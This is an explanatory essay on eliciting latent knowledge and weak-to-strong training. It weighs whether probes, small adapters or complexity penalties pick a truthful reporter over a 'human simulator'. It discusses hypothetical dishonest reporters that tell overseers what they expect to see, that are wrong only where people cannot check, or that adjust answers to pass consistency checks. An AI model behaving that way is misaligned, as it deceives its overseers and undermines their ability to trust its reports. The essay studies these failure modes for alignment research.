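In the quirky models, logistic regression probes on middle layers usually matched the truth in Bob's contexts, but those on later layers sometimes matched the model's output instead. Mallen and colleagues therefore use the earliest layer at which a probe has at least 95% of the best layer's advantage over guessing. If the best layer has an AUROC of 0.90 on Alice's questions, they use the first layer that reaches 0.88. The rule requires no labels from Bob's contexts, though they adopted it after seeing that middle layers worked better. CCS and CRC depended less on the choice of layer, because they rarely followed the model's output at any layer.

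The rule resembles the 2021 proposal to penalise a reporter for the computation behind the activations it reads. That penalty favours truthful reporters if the predictor represents the truth before it computes what people will see. The quirky models seem to fit this pattern, with the correct answer represented in the middle layers and the answer for Bob dominating in later ones.

Earlier layers also have a drawback, since they stay closer to the raw input. Hewitt and Liang found that a linear probe labelled parts of speech slightly more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was lower (26.0 against 31.4). They suggest that words are easier to identify from the first layer, so the probe can rely more on memorised words.

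Christiano and colleagues' counterexample involves a predictor so large that running it takes a lot of computation. If each further step adds substantially to that computation, a reporter can lower its penalty by stopping as soon as it has enough information to answer. A truthful reporter stops when it can determine whether the diamond is in the room. A bad reporter also stops when it can determine that a person will believe the diamond is there. People's beliefs are correct on the training examples, so this shortcut never produces a wrong answer on them. If it saves computation on even some of them, the bad reporter gets a lower penalty than the truthful one.

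Now suppose that a robber first tampers with the camera so that it will always show the diamond, and will carry out the theft only if nobody can notice:

| What the predictor has worked out so far | Is the diamond stolen? | Will a viewer believe it is stolen? |
|---|---|---|
| The robber has tampered with the camera | Not yet known | No |
| The robber has taken the diamond | Yes | No |

After the first step, the bad reporter answers that the diamond is safe. The truthful reporter has to wait for the second step, so its penalty is higher. In the earlier example of the screen that rips, the bad reporter had the higher penalty.

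Whether reading an earlier layer helps depends on the order in which the model works things out. In the quirky models, the false answers plausibly appear late, because fine-tuning added them to a model that could already work out many of the true ones. The order could be reversed in a model that represents what a person believes. The person's belief may depend on a few obvious features of a scene, while the truth depends on a long chain of events. The model could then settle the belief in its early layers, and a probe there might find it before the model has worked out the truth.

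## Does tuning only a few parameters help?

A linear probe can only add up what a model has already computed, so it may be unable to express the truth. An adapter is less likely to exclude the right answer because it leaves the whole network available. If its small size also kept the student from learning the supervisor's mistakes, it would be a more useful restriction than a probe. Burns and colleagues tested LoRA adapters for this purpose and found no benefit.

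### What the first tests found

They trained students on weak labels with LoRA, and none of the ranks they tried improved on ordinary fine-tuning. Several related techniques did no better:

| Technique | How it restricts the student | Result |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA, several ranks | Limits the rank of the change to each weight matrix | No improvement |
| Stronger weight decay | Pulls the weights towards zero | No significant improvement |
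| Dropout | Switches off random units during training | No significant improvement |
| Probe first, then all layers | Starts fine-tuning with a head that already fits the frozen features | No improvement |
| Averaging the weights during training | Smooths out recent changes | No improvement |

A new, untrained output head makes large errors, and training may correct them by disturbing useful features in the layers below. Training a probe first addresses this problem. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) gives a theoretical reason why such damage could matter. It analyses a student that already has a difficult skill from pretraining and learns an easier one from its teacher. Too much training on the teacher's labels can make this student forget the difficult skill.

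The experiments were preliminary. Burns and colleagues say they did not optimally tune each method, and they don't report LoRA scores or list the ranks they tried. A badly chosen rank is unlikely to explain why LoRA didn't help, since no rank helped and they had true labels to compare against. A badly chosen learning rate is a more plausible explanation. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret*, a detailed comparison of the two methods, found that LoRA works best with a learning rate about ten times as high as full fine-tuning does. Burns and colleagues don't mention the learning rate when they describe their LoRA tests.

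They also suggest that regularisation could matter more for students that can fit the weak labels well, since their own tended to be bad at imitating the supervisor.

### EleutherAI's experiments with Llama 3

EleutherAI repeated the weak-to-strong experiment with open models, using Qwen1.5 0.5B as the supervisor and Llama 3 8B as the student. It trained every model with rank-8 adapters for three epochs. For the student, it kept the checkpoint that best matched held-out weak labels and used a version of the confidence loss, except when testing other losses. All the models were almost perfect on 4 of the 25 datasets, and the student always beat its supervisor on the other 21.

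EleutherAI then tried to improve on this result in several ways:

- *Other losses.* The confidence loss beat the ordinary loss on 16 of the 21 datasets. Two significance tests gave p-values of 0.135 and 0.079, which is only weak evidence of a benefit on a typical dataset. Two further losses were not convincingly better than the ordinary one either.
- *Relabelling by the student.* A fresh copy of the student trained on the first student's answers, and EleutherAI repeated this once more. Accuracy did not consistently improve.
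- *Probes on the student's middle layer.* EleutherAI used their answers directly, trained a student on them, or dropped the 10% of weak labels that the probes most disagreed with. All three uses did poorly compared with ordinary weak-to-strong training, although the probes occasionally beat the student.

EleutherAI also varied how strongly it restricted the probes, and stronger restriction did not reliably make them more accurate. For logistic regression, it got the best results with a penalty on the squared weights near 0.01, when the method worked at all. The other main probe, nearest neighbours, answers each question according to the weak labels of the *k* most similar training examples. A larger *k* restricts the answers more because it averages over more examples, but on most datasets accuracy fell steadily as *k* rose.

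EleutherAI suggests that ordinary weak-to-strong training may already draw out nearly everything the student knows about these tasks. Even if it does, the student could score below the ceiling model, which may have learned something new from the true labels. But the students were already trained with small adapters, early stopping and usually the confidence loss, so a further restriction may have had little to add. EleutherAI also warns that the results may not hold for larger models, for which Burns and colleagues found the confidence loss much more effective.

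The experiment shows that a student with a rank-8 adapter can surpass its supervisor. But the supervisor and ceiling models also used rank-8 adapters, so we can't tell what the adapters contributed. A fully fine-tuned Llama 3 might have done better or worse.

### Using LoRA is not the same as testing it

Other weak-to-strong studies have the same limitation. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) trained its supervisors and students with LoRA because of budget constraints. *Trust Functions* kept its students' training recipe fixed and varied which weak labels they saw. Both designs suit the papers' research questions, but neither isolates the effect of a smaller update.

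Mallen and colleagues compared adapters with full fine-tuning when they made their quirky models, but they looked at how well probes work on a model that has already learned to give false answers. The comparison does not test whether an adapter keeps a student from learning to give false answers.

Rank can matter when the labels are correct or contain only random errors. In *Sharp Generalization Bounds for Foundation Models with Asymmetric Randomized Low-Rank Adapters* (2025), the gap between training and test performance on image classification generally widened as the rank increased. *Tight Sample Complexity for Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) derives an estimation error proportional to the rank, so doubling a rank that is already sufficient doubles the excess error. This error varies from one training set to the next, so the theorem is no reason to expect a lower rank to remove a supervisor's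 systematic mistakes.

In other settings, adapter rank can make little difference. *When Sparse Reward Meets Dense Distillation* (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on grade-school mathematics, combining a teacher's feedback on the model's own solutions with a reward for correct answers. Ranks from 8 to 128 gave average rewards between 0.824 and 0.844, with the highest at rank 64. The reward depended on true answers, so the result does not directly concern weak labels.

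### How much an adapter can store

Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, measured the capacity of adapters by training them on random text. Each sequence had 64 tokens drawn from 2,048 possibilities, so each token carried 11 bits and each sequence carried 704. No sequence helped to predict another, so if the trained model could encode a sequence in 500 bits, it must have stored 204 bits about it. Tan and colleagues added sequences until the total number of stored bits stopped growing.

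On a small model with 2.2 million parameters, they obtained these results after long training:

| What training could change | Trainable parameters | Bits stored per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| All weights | 2.2 million | 3.95 |
| Rank 16, all layer matrices | 197,000 | 3.40 |
| Rank 5, MLP matrices only | 38,000 | 3.06 |
| Rank 8, attention matrices only | 37,000 | 2.03 |
| Rank 1, all layer matrices | 12,000 | 2.39 |

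MLP matrices process each position in the text separately, while attention matrices combine information from different positions. The MLP adapter stored about 50% more information per parameter than the attention adapter, with almost the same number of parameters. Two adapters of equal rank may therefore impose quite different limits.

Pretraining made little difference to capacity. On a model with random weights, the rank-16 adapter stored 3.23 bits per parameter, compared with 2.96 on the pretrained model, once training could also rescale the outputs. A limit on rank thus caps how much an adapter can store, but the adapter can store as much information unrelated to the model's knowledge as any other kind. If a student with an adapter favours what it already represents, the preference must come mainly from how training proceeds rather than from the cap.

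The weak labels in these experiments contain far less information than even a rank-1 adapter could hold. According to Thinking Machines Lab, such an adapter on Llama 3.1 8B has about 3 million parameters, so at 2 bits each it could hold 6 million bits. The chess students of Burns and colleagues trained on 50,000 puzzles. If each label picks one of 64 possible moves, the labels contain 300,000 bits in total, or 5% of that capacity. Ten thousand yes-or-no labels would need at most 160,000 bits, even if the supervisor gave each one as a 16-bit probability. The 2-bit figure is an extrapolation, because Tan and colleagues measured only models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, but the adapter's capacity would have to be 20 times lower for the chess labels to fill it.

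Ordinary fine-tuning uses much less than the available capacity. Tan and colleagues trained a rank-4 adapter with 2.2 million parameters on 2,000 addition problems. It stored about 193 bits specific to those examples, less than 0.01% of what it could probably hold. But the adapter also learned arbitrary facts that they planted in another dataset. After 12 exposures to a random two-digit code, it had stored on average 5.4 of the code's 6.6 bits. An adapter this small could therefore also learn a supervisor's individual quirks if the labels repeat them often enough.

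Low rank does constrain training when there is enough data. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024) continued the pretraining of models on code, and its best adapter, of rank 256, needed 20 billion tokens to reach roughly the score that full fine-tuning reached with 4 billion. Thinking Machines Lab tested ranks from 1 to 512 and also found that small adapters fell behind once they ran out of capacity. But in its tests LoRA matched full fine-tuning on small and medium datasets, and a set of yes-or-no labels is small by this standard.

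### What a few parameters can bring out

Even a rank-1 adapter is large compared with what a model needs in order to apply a skill it already has. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, trained only *d* numbers and used a fixed random projection to spread their effect over all of a model's weights:

new weights = pretrained weights + random projection of the *d* numbers

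They then looked for the smallest *d* that achieved 90% of the score from full fine-tuning, which they used as an estimate of the task's *intrinsic dimension*. For two tasks that ask whether a pair of sentences or questions mean the same thing, they found the following:

| Pretrained model | Sentence pairs (3,700 training examples) | Question pairs (363,000 training examples) |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 1,608 | 8,030 |
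| BERT-Large | 1,037 | 1,200 |
| RoBERTa-Base | 896 | 896 |
| RoBERTa-Large | 207 | 774 |

The 90% threshold is easier to meet than it sounds. If full fine-tuning reaches 85% on a balanced yes-or-no task, the threshold is 76.5%, which requires only about three quarters of full fine-tuning's improvement over guessing. Even so, 207 numbers stored at 32 bits each take up less than a kilobyte.

Aghajanyan and colleagues interpret *d* as the description length of a task given the pretrained model, which is close to what a complexity penalty is meant to measure. They found that *d* fell as pretraining continued and was generally lower for larger models. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* found that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters could recover up to half the gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one, while recovering 95% of the gap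 took thousands to tens of thousands.

Measurements in bits are consistent with this. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) compares two ways of encoding a set of training labels. The first encodes each label with the model as it is at that point in training, and the second encodes them all with the finished model. If the first takes 400 bits and the second 300, training has put 100 bits of predictive information into the parameters. *Bits That Count* used this measure and found that when a model already has a capability, a few bits from a single example can elicit much of its best performance.

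These tuning methods don't depend on whether the skill is answering correctly or predicting someone's answer. If a model already predicts what people would say, tuning a few parameters may be enough to make it answer that way, so these findings don't by themselves favour small updates as a way of drawing out the truth.

There is some evidence for this. In Yelp Polarity, one of Aghajanyan and colleagues' tasks, the model has to predict a person's opinion, namely whether a reviewer liked a business. Its intrinsic dimension was consistently lower than that of ANLI, a difficult test of logical inference. But reviewers state their opinions fairly openly, whereas a simulator would have to infer what someone believes about a scene. The quirky models provide more direct evidence, because most of them learned systematic mistakes, and when to make them, with rank-8 adapters.

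A limit on parameters separates the two reporters only if it falls between the numbers of parameters they need. Suppose a direct translator needs 200 parameters and a human simulator needs 300. A limit of 250 would exclude the simulator, but a rank-1 adapter with 3 million parameters would allow both. If the requirements were reversed, the limit of 250 would exclude the translator instead. A LoRA sweep cannot go below rank 1, so experimenters never reach limits this tight unless they adapt only a few matrices of a large model.

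A penalty could still favour the shorter of two reporters that are both allowed, but systematic mistakes in the labels can easily outweigh a small difference in length. At 3.17 bits per mistaken label, as in the earlier Bayesian example, 16 such mistakes outweigh a difference of 50 bits.

### Why LoRA may have made no difference

The capacity measurements suggest that low rank was not an obstacle. Raising the rank may also change the update less than it appears to. *Understanding LoRA Update Complexity Through Stable Rank* reports that the *stable rank* of trained adapters, roughly the number of directions in which the update is strong, is often much lower than their nominal rank. An adapter of nominal rank 64 that makes strong changes in only a few directions may behave much like one of rank 8.

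Another possibility is that full fine-tuning already keeps the student close to the pretrained model. When the weights move very little, a network behaves almost like a linear model on fixed features. Thinking Machines Lab argues that LoRA and full fine-tuning should then learn nearly the same thing if the adapters cover the layers with most of the parameters. With the usual scaling, LoRA's learning curve is also the same for every rank at the start of training, so a short run might give similar students whatever their rank.

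Dong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Discrepancies are Virtue*, analyse weak-to-strong training under this near-linear assumption. They assume that the features relevant to a task occupy only a few dimensions of a large model, and that the teacher's errors come mainly from random noise in its own training labels. In units of that noise, the errors are approximately

teacher's error = teacher's dimensions / true labels

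student's error = shared dimensions / true labels + (student's dimensions / weak labels) × (unshared teacher dimensions / true labels)

Suppose the teacher uses 100 dimensions and 1,000 true labels, and the student uses 20 dimensions and 2,000 weak labels. The teacher's error is 0.1. If they share 5 dimensions, the student's error is 0.005 + 0.01 × 0.095, or about 0.006. If the teacher also uses all 20 of the student's dimensions, the student's error is about 0.021. The formula doesn't include the student's number of trainable weights, so a smaller adapter that left these dimensions unchanged would not reduce the error. Dong and colleagues also find that the student inherits the teacher's errors in the dimensions they share. A mistake that the student represents well would lie in those dimensions.

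It is unclear how closely real students match this picture. In Burns and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning on weak labels made the correct answer easier to read with a linear probe, so the final activations changed usefully. The failure of weight decay is weak evidence either way, because weight decay doesn't specifically keep the weights near their pretrained values.

Burns and colleagues suggest that their students were poor imitators to begin with, which probably explains part of the result. If a student barely copies its supervisor, a restriction has little copying to prevent. But their students did learn some of the supervisor's mistakes, and stopping training at the ideal time would have made many of the students more accurate. An adapter with room for all the labels would not prevent a student from learning those mistakes if training went on long enough.

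Making imitation harder isn't enough to make a student more accurate. When Burns and colleagues added random noise to the weak labels, students reproduced the supervisor's answers less well, especially early in training, but ended up no more accurate. Noise also makes the truth harder to learn, and a very small adapter could do the same.

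## When is simulating the human the simpler computation?

Limiting the size of a head or adapter favours truthful answers only if the truthful reporter is smaller than the human simulator. Christiano and colleagues gave reasons to expect this, but also constructed cases in which the simulator is smaller or faster.

### When translating takes more information

Most of the simulator's complexity is in its model of how a person reasons, which stays the same size however large the predictor becomes. The translator has to map the predictor's variables to human concepts, and that mapping may get more complex as the predictor's model becomes more detailed or less like a person's.

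To count the people in a room, a reporter needs a rule for finding them in the predictor's representation. If the predictor represents solid bodies, that rule may be short. If it represents molecules, the rule must also specify which arrangements of molecules make up a body, and atoms and fields would each add another layer. At some point the rule becomes longer than the whole human model, even for a reporter that answers only this kind of question. Christiano and colleagues admit that the example is unrealistic and that physics has a limited number of layers. They worry more about messy mismatches, where the predictor's concepts are neither finer nor coarser versions of human ones. They think translation may already be quite complex for existing networks.

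They work out a more precise version in Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to three simple rules. The predictor tracks individual cells. The people in this world see only how many cells are alive in each large block and think in terms of a few kinds of object, such as one that moves diagonally at a constant speed. To report where such an object is, the translator has to store the object's cell pattern.

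The smallest diagonal traveller fits in a 3-by-3 square, so 9 bits describe it. A much larger one might fill a square of 1,000 by 1,000 cells, and its pattern could take up to a million bits, although a regular pattern would take fewer. A person would need hardly more words to describe the large object than the small one, since they would mention little beyond its diagonal movement. If the objects are large enough, storing their patterns takes more information than describing everything people believe about them. The predictor's own rules are very short whatever the size of the objects, so the translator can be complex even when the predictor is simple.

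### When simulating takes less computation

A speed penalty can fail for a similar reason. If the predictor has ten trillion variables, the translator may have to look at a large share of them to answer even a simple question. If it performs one operation on each of the ten trillion, and the simulator can always work out a person's answer in a billion operations, the simulator is 10,000 times faster.

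However, the amount of computation the simulator needs may not stay fixed. Christiano and colleagues assume here that it imitates a person who draws the best possible conclusions from the evidence, since the labels may come from people with capable AI assistants. Inferring a video's causes can be extremely hard, and only the translator can reuse the predictor's inferences. The translator's advantage might therefore grow with the predictor.

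The translator is faster than the simulator only if the training questions are hard enough. If a person could answer them all exactly with a modest amount of reasoning, the simulator would need a fixed amount of computation however large the predictor was, and a large enough predictor would make the translator slower. Some inference problems, such as recovering a message from its encrypted form, are hard for everyone, but the predictor can't solve those either, so the translator has no answer to look up.

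The useful questions therefore lie in between. They must take a lot of computation to answer from the visible evidence, the predictor must already have computed the answers, and the developers must have correct labels for them. If the simulator needed a quadrillion operations to answer such a question, the translator, which needs ten trillion, would be 100 times faster. The developers would also have to make sure that no other shortcut could save the simulator even more time.

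Christiano and colleagues thought this counterexample left much more hope than their others, because they couldn't rule out a dataset that gives the translator a large enough advantage. They also think the hardest part of the problem would be solved if the fastest reporter contained a translator, even if the reporter as a whole weren't honest. Developers might then find a way to separate the translator from the rest.

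### Making the simulator's task harder

One way to make simulating the human take more computation is to check whether a reporter's answers make sense together. Suppose that, across many plans, the SmartVault has a 1% chance of stopping a robber and a 1% chance of tampering with the camera so that everything looks fine. Some plans repeatedly access one memory location, which helps corrupt the camera and raises the chance of tampering to 49%. People can see the repeated access but don't know that it has this effect.

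In these plans, the video shows a safe diamond about half the time. A person who considers tampering and a successful defence equally likely will attribute half of those cases to each. The simulator therefore reports tampering in about 25% of the plans and a safe diamond in another 25%. It rarely reports both, although two independent events with those probabilities would coincide about 6% of the time. The translator reports tampering in 49% of the plans and a safe diamond in 1%, and the two coincide about as often as they would by chance. A penalty on suspicious correlations like the simulator's would favour the translator.

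A dishonest reporter could learn to pass the check by adjusting its answers. It would need to detect where human expectations are wrong, but it might not have to run the whole predictor to do so. Christiano and colleagues suggest that a model twice the size of the human's might be enough, even if the predictor is a trillion times the size. Cheating would then still take much less computation than translation. They describe this argument as "very far from watertight" and think some other consistency check might give the translator a large advantage.

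ARC also invited outside proposals and received 197. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* groups them by the counterexamples that defeat them:

- *Reward reporters that react to hidden events.* If two situations produce the same video but the diamond is safe in only one, the simulator gives the same answer in both. However, a bad reporter can use the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers and pick any story that fits the video. Its answers then vary without being true.
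- *Look for signs of a human model.* Developers could penalise a reporter if it is easy to turn into a model that predicts people. A scrambled simulator would escape this penalty because nobody could easily adapt it to another task.
- *Require similar answers in similar situations.* Suppose a robber raises a fake screen a little faster on each attempt, until it goes up between two frames of the video. The simulator's answer changes abruptly at that point and the translator's doesn't. But if the predictor stores facts as sentences, inserting the word "not" is a tiny change in its state and a large change in the world, so the translator's answers can also jump.

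The first two counterexamples assume that simulation is much simpler and faster than translation. The additions then make the simulator only slightly more complex and slower, so it is still simpler and faster than the translator. These proposals might still help when the two reporters are close in complexity and speed, but they can't replace an argument that translation is simple.

### A predictor that already represents people

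In the cases so far, the simulator includes its own model of a person. Christiano's *Teaching ML to answer questions honestly instead of predicting human answers* (2021) considers a predictor that already contains such a model. If the predictor's world model is good enough, it can predict people's behaviour, including the answers that end up in the training set. A simulator then only has to find that prediction and repeat it, while an honest reporter still needs rules for expressing the rest of the world model in ordinary language.

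Christiano illustrates the difference with invented numbers:

| Component | Bits |
|---|---|
| World model, shared by both | 1,000,000,000,000 |
| Part that predicts the human's answer | 1,000 |
| Part that gives the honest answer | 10,000 |

The model of people inside the world model might take billions of bits, but both reporters can use it without adding to their own description length. Given the predictor, the simulator's description length is 1,000 bits and the honest reporter's is 10,000, so a complexity penalty selects the simulator. Pretraining on human text makes this more likely, since the text records what people say and a model can predict it better by representing what they believe.

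Christiano and colleagues nevertheless focused on simulators that build their own human model. They consider these the harder problem in the worst case, because a technique that only stops the reporter from reusing the predictor's knowledge of people would not rule them out. For probes, adapters and early stopping, simulators that reuse the predictor's human model are arguably the more pressing concern, because they add very little to the pretrained network.

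Christiano's proposed remedy is to make the honest part "pay for itself". The developers would train both parts together and require them to agree on a set of carefully checked questions. Most conceivable models of people would use language wrongly and fail this test. If only one in 2^10,000 would pass, then knowing that the two parts agree saves 10,000 bits when specifying the model of people. The total becomes

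world model + 1,000 + 10,000 − 10,000 = world model + 1,000

which is what the simulator alone would cost. At best, then, this step produces a tie.

The developers would break it by adding questions that people ordinarily get wrong but can answer correctly with much more effort and help from AI. These rule out a simulator of the ordinary labeller, but not a simulator of the more careful labelling process. If describing that process takes 2,000 bits, the honest combination is 1,000 bits shorter. Christiano calls the assumptions behind this calculation "somewhat-heroic", and *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, a follow-up that he worked on, identifies many problems with the proposal and ways to patch some of them.

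### Can a probe read what someone else believes?

The stronger argument depends on whether real models represent other people's beliefs in a form that a small reporter can use. *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* (Farquhar et al., 2023) provides evidence that they do. The paper tests CCS, a method that relies on consistency between a statement and its negation. When the prompt included a character's opinion of a film review, CCS often found that opinion instead of the review's actual sentiment.

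CCS can't distinguish the character's opinion from the truth, because an opinion can be as consistent as a fact. If the character thinks a review is positive, she doesn't also think it is negative. The method tends to find whichever consistent feature stands out most in the activations, and an explicit opinion can stand out more than the truth.

*Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (Zhu et al., 2024) tests a case closer to the SmartVault. Its stories describe a change that the main character may or may not notice, so the character's belief can differ from the facts. Linear probes could read both what was true and what the character believed from the model's activations. Shifting the activations along the probes' directions changed how well the model answered questions about beliefs, which suggests that the model uses this information.

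If separate linear probes can read the truth and a person's belief from the same layer, the probes have the same number of weights, so a limit on probe size can't distinguish them, though one might still take fewer bits to specify. These stories make it fairly clear what the character has seen, but a SmartVault simulator would have to represent the beliefs of someone outside the scene whom the input may never mention. Neither experiment shows that models do this unprompted.

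### What mistaken labels cost each reporter

So far we have assumed that the labels are correct. If they contain systematic mistakes, encoding them with a truthful reporter takes more bits. A two-part code like Voita and Titov's measures the increase by adding the bits needed to correct the reporter's answers to match the labels to the bits needed to describe the reporter itself.

Suppose people label 10,000 yes-or-no questions and get 5% of them wrong in a systematic way. A perfect simulator reproduces every label, so it needs practically no corrections. The translator disagrees with 500 labels, and the sender has to say which ones. Listing their positions separately would take about 13.3 bits each, or 6,644 bits in total. A more efficient code takes advantage of the fact that their order doesn't matter, and needs about

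10,000 × (0.05 × log₂(1/0.05) + 0.95 × log₂(1/0.95)) = 2,864 bits

The translator therefore has the shorter total description only if the simulator itself takes at least 2,864 bits more to specify. The required difference depends on the number of labels and on how many of them are wrong:

| Labels | Systematic mistakes | Extra bits for the translator |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50 (5%) | 286 |
| 10,000 | 500 (5%) | 2,864 |
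| 10,000 | 100 (1%) | 808 |
| 10,000 | 10 (0.1%) | 114 |
| 10,000 | 0 | 0 |

If there are no mistakes, any difference between the two reporters decides the matter, however small.

With Christiano's invented lengths, the translator is already 9,000 bits longer than the simulator, and the 500 mistakes widen the gap to 11,864 bits. If the lengths were swapped, the translator would start 9,000 bits shorter and would still be ahead with 10,000 labels. At the same error rate, though, it would lose that advantage at about 31,400 labels. Collecting more labels of the same quality can therefore turn a truthful reporter into a simulator, even if reporting the truth is much simpler.

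Unpredictable mistakes don't have this effect. If half of the 500 mistakes were slips of the hand, the simulator would also need about 1,687 bits to encode those 250, and the translator's disadvantage would fall from 2,864 to 1,177 bits.

A third reporter may beat both. Suppose all 500 mistakes come from a single trick that people overlook, and the predictor represents that trick clearly. A reporter could give the wrong answer whenever the trick occurs and the true answer everywhere else. If 100 bits are enough to describe this exception, the reporter fits all the labels and is only 100 bits longer than the translator, but it is wrong about exactly the questions people can't check. When the Alignment Research Center considered compressing the predictor's state, it similarly expected the best compression to translate in some places and imitate people in others.

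Training a neural network doesn't select the shortest total description, so we can't use these figures to predict which reporter a given training run will produce. But they show why cleaning up a few labels can help more than shrinking the reporter.

### Reasons to expect the truth to be easier to find

The truth may be more salient in a predictor's computation than people's opinions are, because the predictions depend on the truth. In Christiano and colleagues' informal test of whether a model knows a fact, some feature of the model's computation should track the fact, and tracking it should improve the model's predictions. A model trained only on camera images may have no similar reason to represent what a viewer would think.

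This reply is weaker for language models, because what people think affects what they write. A model can predict a witness's statement better if it represents both what happened and what the witness believes happened. Which of the two is more salient may then vary by topic. In arithmetic, truth and common belief nearly always agree, and a rule for the truth covers every case. For a popular misconception, the text may repeat the false belief more often than the correction.

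Simulating the actual supervisor may also take more than a general model of people, because the simulator has to predict these particular labellers, with their instructions, habits and blind spots. Suppose a general model correctly predicts 400 of the 500 mistakes but also predicts 300 that the labellers didn't make. It then mispredicts 400 labels in all, and encoding those exceptions takes about 2,423 bits. Its advantage over the translator shrinks from 2,864 bits to 441, and another 100 false predictions would eliminate it.

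A large model is even less likely to represent the quirks of one particular small model. Imitation would probably be easier if text generated by the weak model were common in the student's pretraining data. Weak-to-strong results obtained without such text may therefore overstate how well weak-to-strong training would work with human supervisors, whose opinions are common in the training data.

Christiano and colleagues also consider the case where someone finds a single neuron that seems to represent the diamond. The neuron might instead represent a person's belief that there is a diamond. They suggest that researchers might be able to rule this out by looking at how the neuron relates to others. For example, a belief should depend on what the person can see, while the diamond's location should not. A size penalty doesn't use this evidence, which could identify the truthful probe even when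 size does not. Using it gets harder if familiar concepts correspond to complicated functions of many neurons.

Many machine-learning researchers were optimistic for a more general reason, hoping that answering as well as one can is a natural thing to learn. In *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, Christiano reports that a large share of the optimists he had spoken to expected to find some way of getting sufficiently capable models to report their beliefs honestly. He objects that predicting people's answers is also natural, particularly for a model whose main task already requires it. Neither side had measured how complex the two computations are.

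### How complex can a translator be?

In an online discussion, one reader questioned the claim that only the translator's complexity grows with the predictor. If AI assistants help the human labellers, a more capable predictor comes with more capable assistants, so a simulator has to imitate people who understand more. Christiano agreed that something like this applies to complexity as well as to speed, but saw two reasons to expect more from speed.

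The first reason is that developers can probably keep producing questions that take more computation to answer, whereas there may be an upper limit on how complex a theory people can discover and use. The other reason is that the assistants would probably share most of their parameters with the predictor. The predictor would then already contain much of the extra complexity, which a simulator could reuse.

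Critics also argued that if the translator can require any amount of computation, no practical training procedure can be sure to find it. Christiano replied that the amount may have no fixed limit and still be small compared with what the predictor uses. For instance, a translator might always take 0.1% as much computation as the predictor, so training both would take little more computation than training the predictor alone.

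That would keep the problem solvable, but it wouldn't make a speed penalty work. Suppose the simulator takes a billion operations and the translator takes 0.1% as many operations as the predictor. Once the predictor uses more than a trillion operations, the translator is slower than the simulator, so the penalty favours the simulator.

Critics also doubted that the size of the predictor limits the size of the translator. The predictor may represent the diamond's location and the walls of the vault without ever working out whether the diamond is inside. The translator then has to work that out, and other questions may need many more steps. Developers can avoid part of this difficulty by limiting the translator to a fixed list of a few questions they care about, because it then needs only the steps for those.

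A further objection applies to any penalty that depends only on the reporter. Two predictors may predict the same video although only one represents the theft. A reporter that gives the best available answer for the less informed predictor may behave just like a human simulator when attached to the other. On this view, training has to account for what the particular predictor represents. One reader doubted the example because a reporter trained on one predictor would more likely produce nonsense when attached to another. Still, the objection is a reason to measure complexity relative to the predictor, as conditional description length does.

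### Should a strong student learn everything its supervisor does?

People on the same forums asked why a strong student, given enough labels, wouldn't learn to imitate its supervisor exactly. If the supervisor behaves well in 90% of its answers and badly in the other 10%, it isn't obvious why the student should learn only the good behaviour.

A student may be able to represent each of a supervisor's behaviours but not their mixture, so imitating a weaker system can require more than that system itself has. Imagine a supervisor that considers two hypotheses about a coin equally likely, one that it always lands heads and one that it always lands tails. If the supervisor picks a hypothesis afresh for each label, the labels look like tosses of a fair coin. A student that knows only those two hypotheses can't explain a mix of heads and tails. It needs a third hypothesis, that the coin is fair,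 which the supervisor never had. Similarly, a computer has to be considerably more powerful than an old games console to emulate it faithfully.

A student that can't learn the mixture of good and bad behaviour would learn whichever available behaviour fits best, which is the good one if it accounts for 90% of the labels. But a strong enough student could treat the bad answers as random noise and learn that they occur 10% of the time. It would then behave well every time if it always gives its most probable answer, but would reproduce the bad behaviour in 10% of cases if it samples answers according to their probabilities.

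Choosing the most probable answer helps only if the bad behaviour is unpredictable. If it always occurs on the same tenth of the questions, a student that can recognise those questions will give the bad answer the highest probability on them. More labels make that pattern easier to learn, so any advantage from failing to imitate the supervisor should disappear once the student is large enough and has enough data.

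One forum proposal is to limit the total influence of the supervisor's labels on the student, however many labels there are. Giving every label the same smaller weight would only slow the imitation, so later labels would have to count for less and less. In the two-part code, if 5% of the labels are wrong and their combined weight never exceeds that of 1,000 ordinary labels, the translator's extra code length never exceeds about 286 bits. The limit would also weaken the evidence against reporters that are wrong for other reasons, and developers would have to set it without knowing how much simpler the truth is than the supervisor's mistakes.

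## What happens when the supervisor is easy to imitate?

If the student already represents what its supervisor would say, a simplicity penalty may favour a reporter that imitates the supervisor over one that reports what the student knows. Ordinary weak-to-strong experiments hardly test this, because their students have little reason to represent one small model's mistakes. Burns and colleagues therefore measured how closely their students imitated their supervisors, and also created weak labels that were much easier to imitate.

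### How much of the supervisor does a student copy?

Overall *agreement*, the share of test questions on which student and supervisor give the same answer, can hide large differences. Suppose that a supervisor answers 60 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly and has two students:

| | Student A | Student B |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees where the supervisor is right (60 questions) | 54 | 60 |
| Agrees where the supervisor is wrong (40 questions) | 24 | 18 |
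| Overall agreement | 78% | 78% |
| Accuracy | 70% | 82% |

Both students agree with the supervisor equally often overall, but student A repeats 24 of the supervisor's mistakes and student B only 18. Agreement on the mistakes is therefore the better measure of imitation.

In language tasks, chess and reward modelling, Burns and colleagues found that larger students agreed with their supervisors less than smaller students did. On the language tasks, the trend was especially strong for questions that the supervisor got wrong. The trend surprised the researchers because larger students have more capacity to fit the supervisor's answers. They suggest that pretrained models may have difficulty fitting the mistakes of smaller ones, at least with limited fine-tuning data.

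Early stopping is unlikely to explain the trend, because agreement also fell with size in chess and reward modelling, where the students trained to the end.

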